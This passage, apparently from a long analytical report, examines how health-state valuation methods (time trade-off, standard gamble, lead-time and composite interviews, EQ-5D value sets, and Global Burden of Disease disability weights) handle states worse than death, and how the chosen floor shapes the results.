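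Perhaps those people did not understand the question. The state had fifteen parts, and Richardson and Hawthorne doubted that many respondents could take them all in. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* (Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2012) found many signs of confusion in an online survey. Of the 2,033 people who completed all five tasks, 7 percent failed a simple logical test, and 248 rated all five states worse than dead even though every set included mild ones. The researchers left 888 people, or 44 percent, out of their main analysis. In the study by Patrick and colleagues, most nursing home residents could not complete or understand the tasks.

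The task may also distort the answers of people who do understand it. Tilling and colleagues cite a finding that values jump around zero in the British data: the differences between neighbouring states there are at least twice as large as elsewhere on the scale. Few states lie just below zero, perhaps because respondents switch to a different task at that point, or because the blunt choice between the state and death exaggerates their dislike of it. These are reasons to distrust particular answers, and they might justify leaving them out or repeating the interview. They are poor reasons for a limit, which keeps a confused answer and moves it to somewhere between 0 and −1. (Leaving answers out has its own risk. The Canadian rules excluded everyone who rated four or five states worse than dead, including anyone who meant it.)

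Torrance chose the limit of −1 for symmetry with the best value, +1. Robinson and Spencer (2006), in *Exploring challenges to TTO utilities*, call the rescaling "arbitrary" and show how to value every state with a single procedure. Richardson and Hawthorne argue that the symmetry is superficial. Above zero, each extra healthy year adds 0.1 to the value. Below zero, successive years take it from 0 to −0.11, −0.25 and −0.43, and the rescaled figure has no simple relation to a year of good health. The best case they can find for symmetry is a voting principle, that everyone should be able to affect the total by the same amount. Applying it to one half of the scale mixes a democratic right with a measure of how strongly people feel.

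Richardson and Hawthorne then argue that −1 is too low. A state as bad as death, they reason, must already be close to the limit of what a person can endure, so it is implausible that another state could be worse by the whole distance between full health and death. They also think it absurd to suppose that anyone would give up tens of thousands of healthy years to avoid one bad one. (They calculate a value of −49,900 for someone who would accept only a fiftieth of a year in the state. Their formula actually gives −499.)

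Their evidence is a survey in which 116 people marked the position of death on a line from the worst imaginable health, at 0, to the best, at 100. The median mark was 10. On a scale where death is 0 and the best health is 1, this puts the worst imaginable health at −10/90, or −0.11. They set their limit at −0.25 to allow for people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale, an adjustment they describe as arbitrary. The line biases answers towards values only slightly below zero, because to express a value of −9, a respondent would have to put death at 90 and fit everything from a life barely worth living to perfect health into the top tenth.

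The argument about endurance seems weak too. People can rate a state as equal to death because it contains nothing they value, as many seem to do with coma, and we can't infer from such a rating how intense suffering can become. Tilling and colleagues see no obvious reason why a year of extreme pain could not outweigh two years of full health, which would be a value of −2. Richardson and Hawthorne's calculations show how much the values depend on the limit. Under an illustrative formula, the same answers gave their worst state an average value of −0.53 with a limit of −1, and +0.02, slightly better than being dead, with a limit of −0.1.

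### Risking the worst state to avoid death

The standard gamble replaces years with risks. For a state better than dead, the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and otherwise death. The value of the state is the p at which the two are equally attractive, so someone who would run a 20 percent risk of death to be cured gives it 0.8. For a state worse than dead, the certain option is death, and the treatment leads either to full health, with probability p, or to the state:

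p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0, so u = −p/(1 − p)

If a person facing certain death would accept up to a 20 percent risk of the state for an 80 percent chance of full health, then p is 0.8 and the value is −0.8/0.2 = −4. If the person would accept at most a 1 percent risk, the value is −99, and at one in a million it is about minus one million. If the person refuses any risk, the value is minus infinity, as in the time trade-off. The York trial moved in steps of 10 percent and recorded the midpoint of the last step, so its lowest possible value was −19, at p = 0.95.

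The formula is correct only if people weigh probabilities at face value, and Dolan cites evidence that they systematically violate expected utility theory, on which the method relies. According to *Health and happiness research topics—Part 2*, people commonly overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. For mild states, the resulting error is small. If someone accepts a 20 percent risk of death but feels it as 25 percent, the state's value should be 0.75 instead of 0.8. For the worst states, the error can be enormous. The "felt" risks in this table are invented to show the effect.

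| Risk of the state accepted | Recorded value | Risk as the person feels it | Value that fits the felt risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4 | 25% | −3 |
| 1% | −99 | 5% | −19 |
| 0.1% | −999 | 2% | −49 |

When the risk is small, the value is roughly −1 divided by the risk. If a person perceives a risk as five times its real size, the state therefore looks about five times as bad as the person thinks it is. The gamble can in principle produce values as low as needed, but very low values depend on the kind of tiny probabilities that the public handled erratically in the forecasting survey, where a new answer format changed the median by a factor of 600,000 or more.

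### Loss aversion

Time trade-off answers may be biased in the opposite direction. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. A respondent who thinks of the ten years as already theirs will be reluctant to give any up, which makes the state look better than it is.

Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, tried to measure and remove this effect in interviews with 100 British adults. The EQ-5D-Y-3L is a version of the questionnaire for children, but respondents also valued its states for themselves. To measure loss aversion, the interviewer offered gambles on length of life, such as an equal chance of gaining five years or losing some number of years, and found the largest loss the respondent would accept. The researchers used these answers and further questions to calculate a coefficient, λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs losses and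 gains equally. The average was 2.09 when people answered for themselves. A few people had coefficients as high as 25, which the researchers capped at 5.

Their correction changes positive values moderately. For a person with λ = 2 who would swap ten years in a state for five healthy ones, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But the correction multiplies negative values by λ. The interview used a newer task, which puts healthy years before the bad state. Uncorrected values from this task cannot go below −1, while corrected values can be much lower. The correction lowered the average for the worst state from −0.18 to −1.62.

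The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Hoogenboom and Lipman assumed that people see healthy years given up as a loss and time in the bad state as a gain. Under another correction they mention, which counts both as losses, loss aversion has no effect on negative values. The size of the fall is also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Among answers below zero, the estimated average for the worst state went from −0.72 to −3.57, about five times as low, although the average λ was about 2 and the cap was 5. Perhaps the people with the lowest values also had the highest coefficients, but almost all of them would have had to be at the cap. Still, the study shows that an average of −0.18 can be much too high if people are especially reluctant to give up years of life. Hoogenboom and Lipman also call the limit of −1 arbitrary and a product of the method.

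### When longer is not simply more of the same

All these formulas require value to be proportional to duration. Someone who would swap ten years in a state for six healthy ones should also swap twenty for twelve and one for 0.6. In their review *Time trade-off*, Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) report that values often change with the length of time in the state. More studies find values falling than rising as the period grows, but the evidence is mixed.

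Part of the variation may come from how people think about time. Someone who cares less about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of life, which lowers the value of a state even if the state is no more unpleasant. In the British task for states worse than dead, the healthy years come last, so such a person will demand more of them, which also lowers the value. Lugnér and Krabbe add that respondents' own life expectancy affects their answers.

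Scores below zero are also based on different lengths of time. A respondent whose answer is −1 has considered five years in the state, while one whose answer is −39 has considered three months. Multiplying −39 by ten years, or by the hundred years of an imagined catastrophe, assumes that every later month would be as bad as those first three.

Some people would accept a severe state for a while but would rather be dead than stay in it beyond a certain point, which researchers call the maximal endurable time. Suppose each of the first five years in a state is worth 0.2 to someone, and each later year is worth −0.6. The average value per year is then 0.2 over five years, −0.2 over ten and −0.4 over twenty. An interviewer who asked only about ten years would record −0.2 and miss that the person would choose to live through the first five. Buckingham and Devlin count such preferences among the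 fundamental problems for the time trade-off.

van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014), in *The Better than Dead Method*, looked for these preferences directly. They asked 291 Dutch adults under 46 to choose between being dead and living in various states for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 years, with 108 such choices for most people. They counted a state as having a maximal endurable time if a respondent preferred five years in it to being dead but preferred being dead to twenty years. About 15 percent of respondents gave this pattern for at least one of the five states that the researchers checked. For individual states the share ranged from 2 to 17 percent, compared with up to 28 percent in an earlier study.

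Some of these answers may be noise, since other choices in the survey were inconsistent. In 35 percent of the cases where someone preferred death to five years in a state, the same person accepted both ten and twenty years in it. Half of all respondents took four seconds or less on a typical question, and the fastest third contradicted themselves in this way more often than the rest.

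## Experiments that moved the floor under the worst states

The British interviews of the 1990s allowed answers as low as −39, which the analysts then rescaled to fit above −1. Later researchers tried to fix the interview itself by giving respondents extra years of healthy life to trade away, so that one kind of question could produce values both above and below zero. They also varied the number of extra years, which changed the lowest possible value. Lowering this floor also lowered many answers that the old floor had not cut off, which should not happen if people have a settled opinion of how bad a state is.

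### Extra healthy years

Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method*, turned Robinson and Spencer's idea of a single procedure into an interview known as the lead-time time trade-off. Life B starts with a period of full health, the lead time, followed by a fixed period in the bad state and then death. Life A is a period of full health followed by death. The interviewer changes the length of Life A until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If the lead time is L years, the bad state lasts t years and Life A lasts x years, then

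x = L + t × u, so u = (x − L)/t

Suppose Life B is a lead time of ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. Someone who finds Life B as good as 13 healthy years gives the state a value of 0.3. Someone who finds it only as good as seven healthy years would give up three years of lead time to avoid the state, so its value is −0.3. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, when the respondent would just as soon die now as live Life B, so the floor is −L/t.

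| Lead time | Time in the state | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | −1 |
| 15 years | 10 years | −1.5 |
| 20 years | 10 years | −2 |
| 5 years | 1 year | −5 |
| 50 years | 10 years | −5 |
| 390 years | 10 years | −39 |

Nobody can imagine living 390 healthy years, so a designer who wants a very low floor has to ask people to judge a year or a few months in the state instead of a decade. The choice of floor matters for comparisons with extinction. In the earlier illustration of two AI catastrophes, the suffering risk became the worse one once a year of suffering was more than 3.2 times as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. An interview with a floor of −1 or −2 cannot record a value that low.

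The method has advantages over the British task. The state always lasts t years, so each healthy year a respondent gives up lowers the value by the same amount, 1/t, down to the floor. Respondents can also give a state a value below zero without being asked whether it is worse than death. The 2009 interviews did not produce the peak at exactly zero that appears in the British data.

Devlin and colleagues see no theoretical reason for values to stop at −1. They point to people who have suffered torture, for whom it could have been better never to have been born. They also give a series of lives that all come to 50 healthy years. One person lives to 50 in full health and dies. Another lives to 51 in full health and then spends a year in a state with a value of −1. A third lives to 52 and then has a year at −2, and a fourth lives to 53 and then has a year at −3, so the trade works the same way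 below −1.

Researchers tried the lead-time method on 109 people in South Yorkshire, using states from the three-level EQ-5D questionnaire. A pilot had shown that ten years of lead time was too little for some people, so they allowed 15 healthy years before the ten years in the state. Sixteen people (15 percent) still gave up all 15 years to avoid the worst state, 33333. The interviewer then asked these people whether they would accept 20 healthy years followed by only five bad ones. The researchers recorded a value of −4 for anyone who still preferred immediate death, although that answer shows only that the value is −4 or lower.

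### Lowering the floor from −2 to −5

To find out how much lead time is enough, Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*, interviewed 207 members of the British public using four versions of the task. Each person valued five states, using two of the versions. One version put the healthy years after the bad state instead of before it, and these years are called "lag time". These are the results for state 33333. The means and medians leave out people who gave up all the extra years.

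| Version | Floor | Mean | Median | Gave up all the extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 healthy years, then 10 in the state | −2 | −0.70 | −0.61 | 21% |
| 10 healthy years, then 5 in the state | −2 | −0.68 | −0.80 | 18% |
| 5 healthy years, then 1 in the state | −5 | −1.77 | −1.50 | 20% |
| 5 years in the state, then 10 healthy | −2 | −0.30 | −0.39 | 28% |

About a fifth of respondents reached the floor whether it was −2 or −5. If respondents had fixed values in mind, fewer would have reached the lower floor, because some of those stuck at −2 would have settled between −2 and −5. Answers above −2 were also lower in the version with the lower floor, when fixed values would have kept them the same across versions. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to framing: people who rated the state as worse than death gave more negative answers when the scale offered them.

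The size of the shift is revealing. In all three versions with lead time, the mean lies 34 or 35 percent of the way from zero to the floor. That is roughly what one would see if people moved a marker a third of the way along a bar on a screen, whatever number of years the bar stood for. (For the other severe state in the study, the figures range from 15 to 22 percent, so the pattern is looser there.)

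Duration seems unlikely to explain the difference, although the version with the lower floor also had the shortest time in the state. The first two versions in the table have the same floor and nearly the same mean, even though the state lasts ten years in one and five in the other. And if some people can endure a bad state only for a short time, a single year should have produced higher values than ten.

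A wider scale also gives mistakes more weight. State 11112 involves moderate anxiety or depression and no other problem. In the version with a floor of −5, 8 percent of answers put this state below zero, compared with about 5 percent in the other two versions with lead time. Some of these answers were far below zero, which helped lower the mean from 0.77 to 0.57.

When respondents gave up all the extra years, the interviewers offered more lead time or less time in the state, which produced a value for most of them. About 5 percent of answers for the worst state still had no value, because the respondent preferred immediate death to every option. With the 20-year lead time, extended where needed, the mean for the worst state is −1.00 if the analyst excludes these answers and −10.58 if each is given an arbitrary value of −100.

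The researchers also tried survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A respondent who runs out of years to trade is like a patient who outlives the trial, because in both cases the researchers know only a limit on the true value. Depending on the statistical curve, the estimated value for the worst state was −1.41 or −1.64 from the versions with a floor of −2, and −3.41 or −4.11 from the version with a floor of −5. The method was meant to estimate values beyond the floor, but its results still depended on where the floor was, and the researchers doubted that the curves fitted well enough to use.

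Putting the five bad years before the ten healthy ones, instead of after them, also raised the mean from −0.68 to −0.30 and doubled the share of positive values from 14 to 28 percent. Impatience would have had the opposite effect, because people who care less about the distant future should mind a state more when it starts today. Perhaps many people find a terrible period easier to accept if things will get better afterwards. An endless catastrophe would offer no such prospect, so there is reason to be careful about applying values from this version of the task to it.

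### The interview in use today

The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D, tested lead time and lag time on a larger scale before it chose a new standard interview. About 400 people took part in each of four countries, and another 6,222 answered online in the Netherlands. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) reports that people again traded away more years when they had more to trade, and that many gave up all the years they could even for states that were clearly not severe. Others rushed, with a median time of 17 seconds per task online. Large numbers ended at exactly zero, which would mean they thought many of the states were equivalent to being dead. In the 2010 British study, each task opened with equal healthy periods in the two lives, so anyone who stopped at once scored zero. A similar starting point could have produced the zeros here.

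The group solved this with the composite time trade-off, which begins with the ordinary ten-year task. Only someone who gives up all ten healthy years goes on to a lead-time task, which adds ten healthy years before the ten in the state. The lead-time task is therefore used only for values below zero, while those above zero still come from the ordinary task.

Janssen and colleagues tried this on 121 people in Rotterdam, using the newer EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which has five levels for each of its five dimensions and can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states. People took more care than in the earlier tests, with a median of 68 seconds per task, and nobody rated a mild state such as 12112 as worse than dead. The worst of the ten states they valued, 53555, had a mean value of −0.10 and a median of 0. Answers for severe states clustered at 0 and −1.

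It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new task. The researchers conducted the Rotterdam interviews themselves, one person at a time, while the earlier respondents had answered online or in groups. A lead-time task might also have worked better with that much help.

Janssen and colleagues list as one benefit of the composite task that analysts do not have to rescale the answers. But its floor is still −1, and the reason for that number is weak. The group chose ten years of lead time to match the ten years in the conventional task. The 2010 British study did not use equal periods, because earlier work suggested that they would miss many values below −1. In the four-country study, which had a floor of −2, 11 percent of respondents valued state 53555 below −1, and the composite task would have recorded all of those values as −1.

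### Fifty healthy years in Taiwan

Researchers in Taiwan added a question to the composite interview for anyone who reached the floor. It offered more healthy years, up to 50, before the ten bad ones, which allowed values as low as −5. Of the 1,000 people in the study, 429 received the question at least once, in 1,071 tasks altogether. In 80 percent of those tasks, the respondent never reached indifference.

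Chang, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 10-year lead-times in EQ-5D-5L*, used the extra answers to estimate a new value set. They fitted it with interval regression, which can use an answer even when only a range for the true value is known. They compared the result with two value sets based on the standard answers. One came from a conventional regression, which treats every −1 as exact. The other came from a Tobit model, which treats each −1 as "−1 or lower" and uses the remaining answers to estimate how far below −1 the true values go.

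| Method | Lowest predicted value |
|---|---|
| Conventional regression | −0.78 |
| Tobit model | −0.96 |
| With lead times up to 50 years | −2.39 |

A person who multiplied years by these weights would count a year in the worst state as two and a half times as bad with the last value set as with the Tobit model. The researchers also compared every possible pair of states. With that value set, the difference between the two grew in 80 percent of pairs and shrank in 11 percent, and in the other 9 percent the better state became the worse one.

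In an invented example, 70 percent of people in state P are fairly content and give it a value of 0.4, while the other 30 percent reject it on any terms offered and are assigned the floor value. In state Q, everyone gives a value of −0.1. With a floor of −1, the averages are −0.02 for P and −0.1 for Q, so P ranks higher. With a floor of −5, P's average falls to −1.22, far below Q's. The floor limits how much any one person's horror of a state can count, so it can determine which of two states ranks as worse.

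An overlapping team examined the same interviews and judged the extra question unpromising. The question did not produce a value for four out of five of the answers it was meant to resolve. Logical contradictions rose from 0.29 to 0.88 percent, though they were still rare. The estimates became less precise, and the predicted values were much lower. Answers below zero also tracked the severity of the states no better than before. Their rank correlation with a simple severity score, the sum of a state's five digits, was −0.41 with the extra question and −0.40 without it.

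The two assessments are compatible because an answer can show that a value is very low without showing how low. If someone turns down 50 healthy years because ten bad ones would follow, the analyst learns that the value is below −5, but not whether it is −6 or −600. Such answers are enough to pull an average down sharply, but the figure of −2.39 depends heavily on the distribution the model assumes for values nobody observed. Chang and colleagues are also cautious, and suggest that economic evaluations might need to rescale the longer range, which would bring back the step the new interview was meant to remove.

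The unchanged correlation is weaker evidence against the question than it looks, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the answers. If four fifths of the people at the old floor moved together to the new one, their order hardly changed, so the correlation could hardly change either.

The offer can also be hard to picture. A 60-year-old who accepts 50 healthy years and ten bad ones would die at 120. Some refusals may reflect disbelief in the offer, or a lack of interest in such distant years, as much as a judgement about the state.

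### What a negative answer measures

A correlation of about −0.4 means that lower values tend to go with worse states, but only loosely. The link is loose partly because the severity score treats one step of pain as equal to one step of mobility, and partly because of differences between people. The correlation would also be stronger if it included mild states. Still, the link seems too loose to justify treating a value of −0.8 as twice as bad as a value of −0.4.

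Devlin and colleagues suggested in both of their lead-time studies that respondents who give up all the available years may be signalling that a state is very bad, rather than weighing it against a number of years. The clusters of responses at 0 and −1 are consistent with this, as is the fifth of respondents who reached the floor wherever it was set. The 2010 paper also raises the possibility that some people talk themselves into a "bravado" response and then stick to it.

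The evidence that people's values carry real information comes from averages. In every version of the 2010 task, state 33333 had a lower mean than 23232, the other severe state. People's values also implied a ranking that agreed well with the one they had given directly for the same states. So groups of people can tell bad states from worse ones, even if their numbers depend on the scale.

People's answers about death are less consistent. In the 2009 study, people first sorted cards for ten health states, full health and death, and on average they put death last, below even 33333. Many then gave up lead time to avoid states they had just ranked above death. Devlin and colleagues suggest that putting death last may be a gut reaction that fades as people think harder about the states. They also suggest that people may arrange the cards as a sequence of declining health that ends in death.

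After the last task, the 2010 interviewers asked whether 33333 was better or worse than being dead. Of the 139 people with a negative value for the state, 97 called it worse than dead, 34 called it about the same and eight called it better. Of the 68 people listed with a positive value, 43 also called it worse than dead, which appears to contradict their earlier answers. But these 68 people are 33 percent of the sample, and elsewhere in the paper only 14 percent of answers for this state are positive. The 19-point gap is close to the share of people who gave up all their extra years. If the analysis counted those people as positive by mistake, most of the apparent contradictions would disappear.

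The feedback questions raise a more basic problem, because they show what people had in mind as they answered:

| Statement about the tasks | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I took into account that some treatment or relief might be provided | 48% |
| I thought I could choose the longer life, then die when the bad state began | 40% |
| Being too much of a burden on my family was an important consideration | 61% |
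| A very bad state can get harder to cope with over time | 82% |
| People can get used to a very bad state | 37% |

The first two thoughts make a state look better than it is. Lead time also brings back the problem of planned suicide, which the York group had tried to avoid by putting the bad years first. To someone planning suicide, the longer life is worth at least its lead time, so they have no reason to trade away any of that time and will never give the state a negative value, however terrible it is. Concern about being a burden makes a state look worse, because it adds harm to other people to the badness of the experience. None of this would apply neatly to victims who could expect no relief, could not die and had no family to burden.

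### Three British value sets

British researchers have produced three value sets for the EQ-5D in adults. The first, from the 1990s, uses the three-level questionnaire, and the other two use the five-level version. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives a set for England, and *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the whole UK. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applies all three to adults in a national health survey. The last row of the table gives the share of people whose health scored below zero.

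| | UK, 1990s | England, 2017 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in the questionnaire | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Valuation task | Older time trade-off, negative answers rescaled | Composite time trade-off and paired choices | Composite time trade-off |
| Lowest value | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
| Adults below zero | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

A year in the worst possible state offsets about three and a half months of full health on the English scale and nearly seven months on the newest one. The share of states rated worse than dead has varied even more. It is about a third of the 243 states on the oldest scale and 5.1 percent of the 3,125 states on the English one.

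The questionnaire cannot explain the difference between the two newer sets, because both use the same one. In the last row, both sets score the same people's answers from 2017, yet one adult in 200 is in a state worse than dead according to one set but not the other. The figure for the oldest set comes from a different group, surveyed in 2014. Unlike the earlier of the two newer studies, the latest one covered all four nations of the UK, had no paired choices, had stricter interview checks and used a Tobit model. In Taiwan, switching from conventional regression to a Tobit model alone lowered the bottom value by 0.18. British opinion may also have changed by the time of the new interviews in 2023, but that effect cannot be separated from the others using these studies.

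The oldest and newest sets have nearly the same lowest value, but this doesn't show that the public's view of the worst illnesses has stayed the same for 30 years, because the two numbers are hardly comparable. The old figure comes from rescaled answers, and before the rescaling 32 of the 42 states in the interviews had a negative average. The new figure comes from answers that could not go below −1, with a model used to estimate the values below that floor. The two questionnaires also describe their worst states differently.

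There is better evidence that people's priorities have changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now carry more relative weight, while mobility and self-care carry less. Pain is still the biggest concern. OHE adds that the new questionnaire and the new interview may explain part of this shift. Cheng and colleagues make the broader point that there is no external standard for judging whether one of the three sets is more accurate than the others.

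The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are good value for the health service, had to choose one anyway. It never accepted the English set, because independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the model. According to Cheng and colleagues, these included how some interviews were conducted and how illogical answers were handled, and the criticisms remain contested. NICE asked for a new study with stricter checks. In an April 2026 consultation document, NICE (2026) called the case for adopting the resulting UK set strong, mainly because the old data came from the early 1990s and the methods had improved. It adopted the set on 27 August 2026 in an interim methods statement, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

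The change affects decisions even though the two ends of the scale have barely moved. The new set's values are higher on average and fall in a narrower range, especially for mild and moderate illness. Extra years of life with an illness are therefore worth more, and relief from the illness is worth less. NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 past decisions, in which the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12 percent for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59 percent for medicines that relieve other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without extending life. If the price stays the same, that rise means the same relief now counts for 37 percent less.

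## Paired comparisons and the weights used to measure the burden of disease

In trade-off interviews, people have to name a number of years or a level of risk, which many find harder than saying which of two conditions is worse. One person's answer to that simpler question only ranks the two conditions. Answers from many people can yield a cardinal scale, which shows how much worse one condition is than another, because people disagree more often about conditions that are similar in severity. Economists call surveys of this kind discrete choice experiments. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to hundreds of diseases and injuries worldwide, gets its disability weights from a simple version of this method.

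### From disagreement to distance

Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, trace the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, which dates from 1927. Thurstone assumed that each item has a position on a scale and that people's impressions of it scatter around that position. When two items lie close together, the impressions overlap and people disagree about the order. When they lie far apart, nearly everyone agrees. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the share p of people who call state B worse than state A gives the distance between them:

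distance = Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

Suppose 76 percent of people call migraine worse than a broken wrist, and 66 percent call severe depression worse than migraine. The distances are 0.71 and 0.41, which add up to 1.12, so the model predicts that 87 percent will call severe depression worse than a broken wrist. If the survey finds a share close to 87 percent, the distances are consistent with a single scale.

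The method's weak point is that it infers how far apart two conditions are in severity from how much people disagree about which is worse. Almost everyone would agree that a sprained ankle and a paper cut are worse than the same sprained ankle alone, so the model would infer a large difference, although a paper cut is trivial. Surveys mostly pair quite different conditions, so the problem is rarely this obvious. But the method measures how reliably people can tell two states apart, which need not match how much worse one of them is.

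### When nearly everyone agrees

When two states are far apart, the estimated distance between them depends heavily on the assumed shape of the scatter. This table shows that distance under three possible shapes, relative to the distance between two states on which 75 percent of people agree.

| Share who agree | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
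| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 5.5 | 8.4 | 3,183 |

The burden-of-disease surveys use the normal distribution, and many discrete choice experiments use the logistic. The Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, is included only to show how much the choice of distribution can change the answer. With different distributions, a person who believes the worst suffering is thousands of times as bad as a mild illness and a person who believes it is five times as bad could both expect 99.99 percent agreement.

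More data would help only slowly. Salomon, Vos and colleagues collected 379,492 comparisons of 220 health states for *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). Spread evenly over all 24,090 possible pairs, these would give about 16 answers per pair. If 95 percent of people agree on a pair, 16 respondents will still be unanimous 44 percent of the time, so a unanimous result can't distinguish 95 percent agreement from 99.99 percent.

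In the middle of the scale, the analyst can work around this by adding up the short distances between neighbouring states. This does not work for a state far worse than everything else on the list, because no other state is close enough for people to disagree about which of the two is worse. Researchers would have to fill the gap with intermediate states and ask about those too.

Careless answers also make very different states seem closer together than they are. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, found that only 71 percent of 7,810 people gave the same answer when they saw the same pair twice. The model predicts some changes of mind about close pairs, but inattention probably explains part of the rest. If one person in ten answers at random, agreement cannot exceed 95 percent on average, however different the states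 are. Under the normal distribution, the distance estimated by directly comparing two states could then be at most 2.4 times the distance for a pair with 75 percent agreement.

### Where to put zero

Choices between health states don't determine the scale's unit or zero, so the analyst needs two fixed points. The analyst assigns 1 to full health and 0 to either immediate death or living for zero years in any state, which the QALY model treats as identical.

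Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, tested whether the two are identical by surveying 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. Each person answered 18 two-part questions. In the first part, they chose between two equally long lives in different EQ-5D-5L states. In the second, they chose between one of those lives and a third option, which was a shorter life in full health in 15 of the questions and immediate death in the other three. The lives in impaired health lasted between six months and 15 years.

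When the researchers assumed that every year counts equally, immediate death had a value of −2.1 on a scale where zero years of life had a value of 0. People avoided it as if it meant losing about two healthy years on top of the years they would actually lose. Moving the zero to immediate death therefore widens the gap between zero and full health from 1 to 3.1. When that gap is rescaled to 1, every loss of health shrinks to about a third of its former size. With the same answers, the worst state rises from −1.03 to 0.34.

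The researchers then allowed later years to count for less, and estimated that people discounted the future by about 23 percent a year. Suppose someone finds ten years in a health state as good as three healthy years. The usual calculation, without discounting, gives the state a value of 0.3. With discounting at that rate, the value is about 0.56, because the last few of the ten years hardly matter to the person.

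| Value of the worst state | Zero years of life = 0 | Immediate death = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | −1.03 | 0.34 |
| Later years count for less | −0.54 | −0.21 |

With discounting, immediate death still had a value of −0.28, so it did not coincide with zero years of life, the other candidate for zero. Pullenayegum and colleagues suggest that people interpret "immediate death" in different ways, and recommend using zero years as the anchor. Their preferred figure of −0.54 is close to the −0.61 from a separate study in the same country that used composite time trade-off interviews. This gives some support for using the new method as a cheaper substitute for those interviews, but it is weak evidence about extreme suffering, because the interviews cannot record an answer below −1.

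The discount rate would also cause problems when harms last a long time. At 23 percent a year, a hundred years in a terrible state counts as only about 11 percent worse than ten years. The rate may describe how people answer survey questions, but it does not reduce what a victim would suffer in the ninetieth year.

### Trading numbers of people

Before it adopted paired choices, the Global Burden of Disease study based its 1996 weights on a panel of ten health experts who judged 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The panel largely used two versions of the person trade-off, in which respondents trade numbers of people instead of years or risks.

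In the life-extension version, a panellist decides how many people with a condition would have to gain a year of life to match 1,000 healthy people gaining a year. If the answer is n, the disability weight is 1 − 1,000/n. In the cure version, the panellist decides how many people would have to be cured of the condition for a year to match that extra year for the 1,000 healthy people, and the weight is 1,000/n. An update for 2004 gave blindness a weight of 0.6, which corresponds to 2,500 blind people in the life-extension version and about 1,667 in the cure version.

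Arnesen and Nord objected to the life-extension version on ethical grounds in *The value of DALY life* (1999). To give blindness any weight above 0, a panellist has to favour extending the lives of sighted people over those of the same number of blind people. A panellist who refuses to do that must answer 1,000, which gives blindness a weight of 0 and so treats it as no loss at all. Yet a person can consistently think that blindness is a serious loss and that blind people have an equal claim to stay alive.

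Only the cure version can rate a condition as worse than death, which has a weight of 1. If a panellist thought that freeing 100 people from a condition was worth as much as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people, the cure version would give the condition a weight of 10. The life-extension version can't go above 1, because 1 − 1,000/n stays below 1 however large n becomes. A panellist who has to reconcile the two answers in a single weight therefore can't rate any condition as worse than death.

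### Asking who is healthier

For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon's group replaced the experts with the public and the person trade-off with a much easier question. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in everyday language and said which of the two was healthier. In the 2012 paper, Salomon and colleagues reported answers from 13,902 people in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and from 16,328 people who took an open survey online. The 2015 paper added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, for a total of 60,890, and gave weights for 235 states. The Global Burden of Disease study has continued to use the 2015 weights, as Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) noted in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*

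These are the highest:

| State | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |
| Untreated spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.732 | 0.544–0.871 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.719 | 0.534–0.858 |
| Moderate to severe opioid dependence | 0.697 | 0.510–0.843 |

The country surveys mostly agreed on the relative severity of the health states. Their results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But small changes in wording could change a weight substantially. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers revised the description to include difficulty communicating and relating to other people.

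Later national surveys also differ on the weights of individual states, including the worst ones. Haagsma and Charalampous surveyed 3,994 Dutch adults and got a weight of 0.341 for acute schizophrenia, less than half the global figure and lower than the weight of 0.468 for the milder, residual phase of the illness. In Japan, Nomura and colleagues got a higher weight for a moderate episode of infectious disease than for a severe one, which they think may be due to a translation error.

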